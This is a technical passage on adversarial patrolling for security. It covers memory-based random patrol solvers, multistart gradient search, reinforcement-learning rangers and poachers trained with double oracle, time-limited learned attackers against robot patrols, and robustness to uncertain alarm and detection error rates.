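The best patrol may need to use both memory and randomness. *Minimizing Expected Intrusion Detection Time in Adversarial Patrolling* (Klaška, Musil and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two targets on either side of a central point, each one step from it. Until the patroller arrives, an attack does 1 unit of damage per turn at one target and 2 at the other. No fixed route keeps the expected damage below 8, and the best random patrol without memory allows 7.7. The expected damage falls to 6 if the patroller always goes to the higher-damage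 target after visiting the lower-damage one, and otherwise chooses between them with equal probability.

### How the solver scores a patrol

*Regstar* scores a patrol by its worst case. For each step e the patroller might take and each target t, it computes C(e, t), the probability of catching an attack on t that begins as the patroller sets out on e. Repeat visits count as they do for the robots that turn back at random, and each target can have its own q. The attacker's gain is the largest value of π(t)(1 − C(e, t)). To avoid listing every route, the program works backwards from the target, merging routes that begin in the same state and take the same time. It multiplies by 1 − q whenever a route passes the target again.

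This calculation treats visits as independent. It also assumes that the attacker sees the patroller's next move as soon as the patroller sets out. On the line X–Y–Z, this second assumption raises the attacker's gain against the best memoryless patrol from 1/4 to 1/2, because the attacker can strike X after seeing the patroller leave Y for Z. Scores are therefore comparable only if they rest on the same assumption about what the attacker sees.

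Some versions of the method don't allow for overlooked attacks. In Klaška and colleagues' model, for example, the first visit always ends the attack. None of these solvers handles alarms. A planner could compute the patrol first and then use the linear program for alarm responses to decide what to do when an alarm sounds, as in the covering-cycle algorithm. But the solver doesn't account for those responses when it computes the patrol, so the combination might not be the best one.

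### Many random starts

The search begins with random probabilities. The program computes how the score would change if each probability changed slightly, moves them all a little in the direction that raises the score, and repeats until the score stops rising. It then starts again from new random probabilities and keeps the best patrol from all the runs.

*Regstar* tests this on office buildings with ten offices on each floor and a q of 0.9. Every office is equally valuable. The table gives the attacker's gain against the best of 200 patrols, and the share of runs that scored at least 90% as well as the best:

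| Memory values per place | One floor: attacker's gain | One floor: good runs | Three floors: attacker's gain | Three floors: good runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no memory) | 0.73 | 6% | 0.71 | 3% |
| 2 | 0.59 | 28% | 0.68 | 5% |
| 4 | 0.53 | 83% | 0.56 | 3% |
| 8 | 0.48 | 22% | 0.44 | 1% |

Memory helps a lot here because the corridors leave few routes. It helps less on a fully connected map of 18 cash machines in Montreal, where adding the fourth memory value raised the best score only from 80 to 81 and more than tripled the time per run.

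With three floors and eight memory values, only about two of the 200 runs came close to the best result. A planner who made only 20 runs would probably have missed both, and even the best of the 200 may be far from the true optimum.

In another test, the optimum was known. Each attack took just long enough for a patroller with perfect detection to visit every office in time. With three memory values per place, the best of 500 runs scored 55 out of 100. With four, 1.2% of the runs found the perfect patrol, and with six, 12.2% did. These rates imply that a planner using four values would need about 250 runs, or about 80 minutes, for a 95% chance of finding it. With six values, 24 runs would be enough and would take about 30 minutes, even though each run takes nearly four times as long.

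In *On-the-fly Adaptation of Patrolling Strategies in Changing Environments*, Brázdil, Klaška and colleagues (2022) improved the search by adding random noise to each step and computing the slopes more efficiently. On a two-floor building with eight memory values, the time to compute the slopes fell from 186 to 0.06 seconds. Scoring the patrol still takes 0.8 seconds, so a whole step is about 200 times faster. Most runs on that building now end close to the best patrol found. The paper defines the game with perfect detection, but Kůr and colleagues have since used the same program with a q of 0.9.

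### How much memory each place needs

Giving every place the same amount of memory wastes most of it. In the earlier example with three targets around a hub, the best tour for attack times of 4, 8 and 8 turns needs four memory values at the hub, two at the 4-turn target and one at each 8-turn target.

Kůr and colleagues find the amounts of memory automatically. Their method starts without memory and runs the gradient search until it stalls. It then takes each attack that gains at least 75% as much as the worst one and works out how each probability would have to change to reduce that attack's gain. On the line X–Y–Z, the patroller at Y should go to X more often to stop attacks on X, and to Z more often to stop attacks on Z. These changes conflict, so Y gets a second memory value. In general, each state gets one memory value for each different pattern of changes to its probabilities, and the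 search starts again.

The automatic method was tested on more than 50 maps, with 200 runs of up to three minutes for each setting. On nearly all of the maps, it did better than giving every place the same amount of memory. On two-floor offices, four memory values per place are enough for a perfect patrol. The automatic method found such a patrol within the time limit, but no run with equal memory did.

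The main alternative was a simple rule that gives each place as many memory values as it has exits. It also solved the two-floor offices, but it gave too little memory on star-shaped maps like the one with the hub, and too much on open terrain with 33 places. The automatic method did well on both, but it did worse than the simple rule on a large airport map, where damage grew with time. A planner can try both, since the simple rule takes no effort to set up.

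### When the search stalls

More memory doesn't help if the search has no slope to follow. In the small layout A–B–w–C, a random starting strategy gives every move some probability, so the attacker can wait until the patroller reaches C, then attack A and gain 1. Small changes in the probabilities don't reduce that gain, because the patroller can't get back in time. The slope of the gain at this worst attack is zero, so the search may stop there, even though alternating between A and B would lower the gain to 0.3.

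The search could still escape if a step set the chance of leaving B for w to exactly zero, but a planner shouldn't count on this. It is safer to run the solver again without the least valuable targets, and to score a few simple hand-made patrols on the full map. A computed patrol that scores worse than one of these is a clear sign of a poor local optimum. If only a few runs reach the best score, the planner should suspect that a better score is possible.

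### Switching to a new patrol

A planner may replace one good patrol with another because of new estimates or a closed road, and the switch can leave a target exposed. Brázdil and colleagues give an example with three targets in a triangle, each two turns from the others, and attacks that take six turns. A patroller who keeps walking round in either direction catches every attack, but one who reverses direction at the wrong moment reaches one target seven turns after an attack there began.

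One remedy is to start the new search from the old patrol, so that the two stay similar. On a map of 15 places in Vancouver, this gave better patrols and much smaller openings when the changes to the map were small, and each step of the search took about a tenth of a second. If the old patrol still works on the new map, another remedy is to switch at a random moment, chosen by tossing a heavily biased coin at each place. This can be slow, since by the paper's formula, keeping the extra risk below 1% with an attack time of 64 turns could mean waiting more than 6,000 moves on average.

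### Learning to follow footprints

Gradient methods assume that the patroller learns nothing during the patrol. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Green Security Games with Real-Time Information*, study a ranger who learns from a poacher's footprints while patrolling. The poacher enters a park at a random entrance and sets snares. Both players leave footprints, and each sees the other's only in the square they are in.

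The ranger's strategy is a neural network. Its input is a stack of 19 grids, each the size of the map:

- Eight show the poacher's footprints that the ranger has found, by direction and by whether they enter or leave a square.
- Eight show the ranger's own footprints in the same way.
- The last three show the ranger's position, the chance that a snare catches an animal in each square, and the time.

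The network estimates the total future reward for moving in each of four directions and for standing still, and the ranger takes the action with the highest estimate. The network is trained on simulated patrols (300,000 for a 7 × 7 map), adjusting its estimates to match the rewards. In one example, the trained ranger followed footprints to the poacher, then went to the corner where the poacher had probably entered and removed a snare there.

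In this game, a ranger who enters a square finds any snare in it. A planner could set the detection probability q below 1 by changing the simulator, since the method needs no formula for q. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Green Security Games with Real-Time Information* (2022) offers a model for the same game that trains faster and that people can interpret, which matters if rangers have to trust its advice.

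### Training a ranger and a poacher against each other

A ranger trained against one poacher learns to beat only that poacher. Wang and colleagues therefore use double oracle, which adds a newly trained ranger and poacher to the list of strategies in each round. Tong and colleagues later applied the same method to security alerts.

If the game is finite and zero-sum and the replies are exact, the method ends at an equilibrium, because it stops only when neither side has a better reply. This guarantee doesn't hold with trained replies, since failing to find a better reply may only mean that the training was too short. On larger maps, the method also completed only four or five rounds in three to five days.

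Their version, DeDOL, makes three changes. It starts from sensible hand-made strategies instead of random networks. It first trains separate rangers for each entrance. It also trains each new reply against an opponent who picks a strategy from the list at random 15% of the time, so that the reply doesn't fit one mixture too closely. On the smallest maps, the third change raised the ranger's score from 0.60 to 0.73 in one case and from 0.12 to 0.64 in another.

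The table gives the ranger's score on maps with randomly placed animals. The sweeping ranger walks along the boundary until it finds footprints and then follows them.

| Map | Sweeping ranger | Plain double oracle | DeDOL | Near-exact method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | −0.04 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 1.01 |
| 5 × 5 | −1.91 | −8.98 | −0.42 | too large |
| 7 × 7 | −4.06 | −10.65 | −0.54 | too large |

On the larger maps, the plain method did far worse than the simple sweep, even after days of training. DeDOL beat both, but its scores there are probably too high because they come from tests against a trained poacher, which may have missed a better strategy. Only the 3 × 3 scores use the poacher's exact best response.

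Recent work has found other ways around inexact replies. In capture the flag, *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (2026) computes the attacker's reply exactly, because the attacker has few strategies, and trains only the defender. This approach also suits most patrols, since an attacker who strikes once has far fewer plans than the patroller. *R2PS* (2025) trains pursuers on many maps, guided by strategies from dynamic programming. On real street maps they had not seen before, these pursuers did better than pursuers trained on the same maps with double oracle.

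Double oracle can also handle penalties for false alarms. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing* (2026) adds such a penalty to a detector's loss, so the game is no longer strictly zero-sum. But the penalty depends only on the detector's strategy, so counting it as a gain for the attacker wouldn't change which attack is best. A planner can therefore still solve the game as if it were zero-sum.

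### Testing with the strongest attacker

To test a patrol, the planner keeps it fixed and looks for the attacker's best reply. Against a finite-memory patrol without alarms, this needs no training, because the attacker only chooses a target and the step on which to strike, and the solver already computes its score against the best such choice. Simulating a few thousand of the worst attacks with separate code is still worthwhile, because it can catch mistakes in the map or the program. For a small site with alarms, the planner can find the best reply by dynamic programming, with the active alarms as part of the state.

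In larger games, the planner has to train the attacker, and the trained attacker's gain is a lower limit on what a perfect attacker could gain. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) measured how close such training comes to the exact answer in games where that answer was known. In two small games, a trained network found between 86% and 97% of the possible gain. In a large poker game, it found 99% against a player who acted at random but only 69% against one who always called. A search built on simple poker rules found 65% against the random player and 99% against the one who always called. The better result was 99% in both cases, so a planner should use several kinds of attacker and keep the highest gain.

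Testing a patrol strategy against the attacker it trained with can be badly misleading. Mareddy trained a patrol drone and an attacker together, each learning from the other's latest behaviour. The drone stopped 25% of attacks in the first half of training but only 9% in the second, as the attacker found a weakness. In another set of runs with a larger battery, the drone stopped 29% of attacks on average and 66% at its peak. A planner who saved the drone's strategy at that peak would have been judging it by its results against a temporarily weak attacker.

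### Attackers with an hour or less

The strongest attacker has unlimited time to watch. In *Time-Constrained Intelligent Adversaries for Automation Vulnerability Testing*, Ward, Bott and colleagues (2025) built an attacker limited to between five minutes and an hour. As it watches, it trains a neural network from scratch to predict whether an attack on a given place would succeed, based on the robots' positions and speeds and the time since each place was last visited. Each moment it observes becomes a training example once enough time has passed to see whether an attack begun then would have worked. The attacker spends at least half its time watching, then strikes when the network predicts success.

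They tested it on simulated patrols by 1 to 12 robots on three maps, with attacks that took from 30 seconds to three minutes. It succeeded 60% of the time with five minutes to watch and strike, 71% with 20 minutes and 76% with an hour. The table compares its success with that of three other attackers, averaged over all settings:

| How the robots choose where to go | Random attacker | Strikes when a robot leaves | Learning attacker | Knows all future moves |
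|---|---|---|---|---|
| By bidding for places | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| By expected time since last visit | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| By learning from past patrols | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| At random among neighbours | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.74 | 1.00 |

The bidding robots ranked worst against the attacker who strikes as soon as a robot leaves, but best against the learning attacker, so testing with only one simple attacker can reverse the ranking. Random movement did worst against the learning attacker because it sometimes left large areas unvisited for a long time. Unpredictable patrols still need regular coverage, which Lin's perimeter schedule provides.

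The last column is too pessimistic for random patrols, because it assumes the attacker knows how every future random choice will turn out. An attacker who knew only the probabilities would do no better than that, and one who used them perfectly would do at least as well as the learning attacker. All the figures also assume that a robot never overlooks an attack, so they would be higher if q were below 1.

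Ward and colleagues repeated the test with recordings of three real robots moving at random around an office. Given 20 minutes, the learning attacker succeeded in 84% of 90-second attacks, compared with 44% for the simple attacker, which strikes when a robot leaves. For 30-second attacks, the simple attacker succeeded in all 25 recordings and the learning attacker in 23. That difference could easily be due to chance, but it is a reason to keep simple attackers in the test.

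### Varying the error rates

A patrol can look excellent at the estimated error rates and fail at slightly different ones. The small layout shows how to check for this. Suppose each target has its own alarm, only C's alarm sounds falsely, and the attacker can wait 250 turns. The estimates are α = 0.1, φ = 0.0005 and q = 0.9, and a patroller who stays at a place gets a fresh look each turn. By calculation, the attacker gains:

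| Error rates | Wait at B, answer every alarm | Wait at B, ignore C's alarm | Alternate between A and B without alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| As estimated | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| α = 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| φ = 0.001 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| q = 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| All three changes | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.40 |

Answering every alarm is the best plan at the estimated rates, but any one of the three changes removes its advantage, and all three together make it the worst plan. Varying one rate at a time would have missed most of this danger. Ignoring C's alarm is 0.09 worse than answering every alarm if the estimates are right, but at least as good as every other plan in the remaining rows. A planner who thinks the estimates are only roughly right should probably choose it.

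On a larger site, a solver can search for the worst error rates itself. *Robust Reinforcement Learning Under Minimax Regret for Green Security* (Xu, Perrault and colleagues, 2021) uses this kind of search for uncertain poacher behaviour. The paper's records from Queen Elizabeth National Park suggest that patrols deter poachers from a cell and push some of them into neighbouring ones, but the strength of these effects is uncertain. A patrol's regret is how far it falls short of the best patrol for the same values of these effects. The method treats nature as an opponent that picks the values with the largest regret, and it uses double oracle to search for the patrol whose largest regret is smallest.

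In the table above, the largest regret is 0.15 for answering every alarm, 0.10 for alternating and 0.09 for ignoring C's alarm. The choice of strategy depends on the range of rates the planner allows. For example, if α, φ and q could only be better than estimated, answering every alarm would be best across the whole range. The range should therefore come from the staged intrusions and hidden-snare trials.
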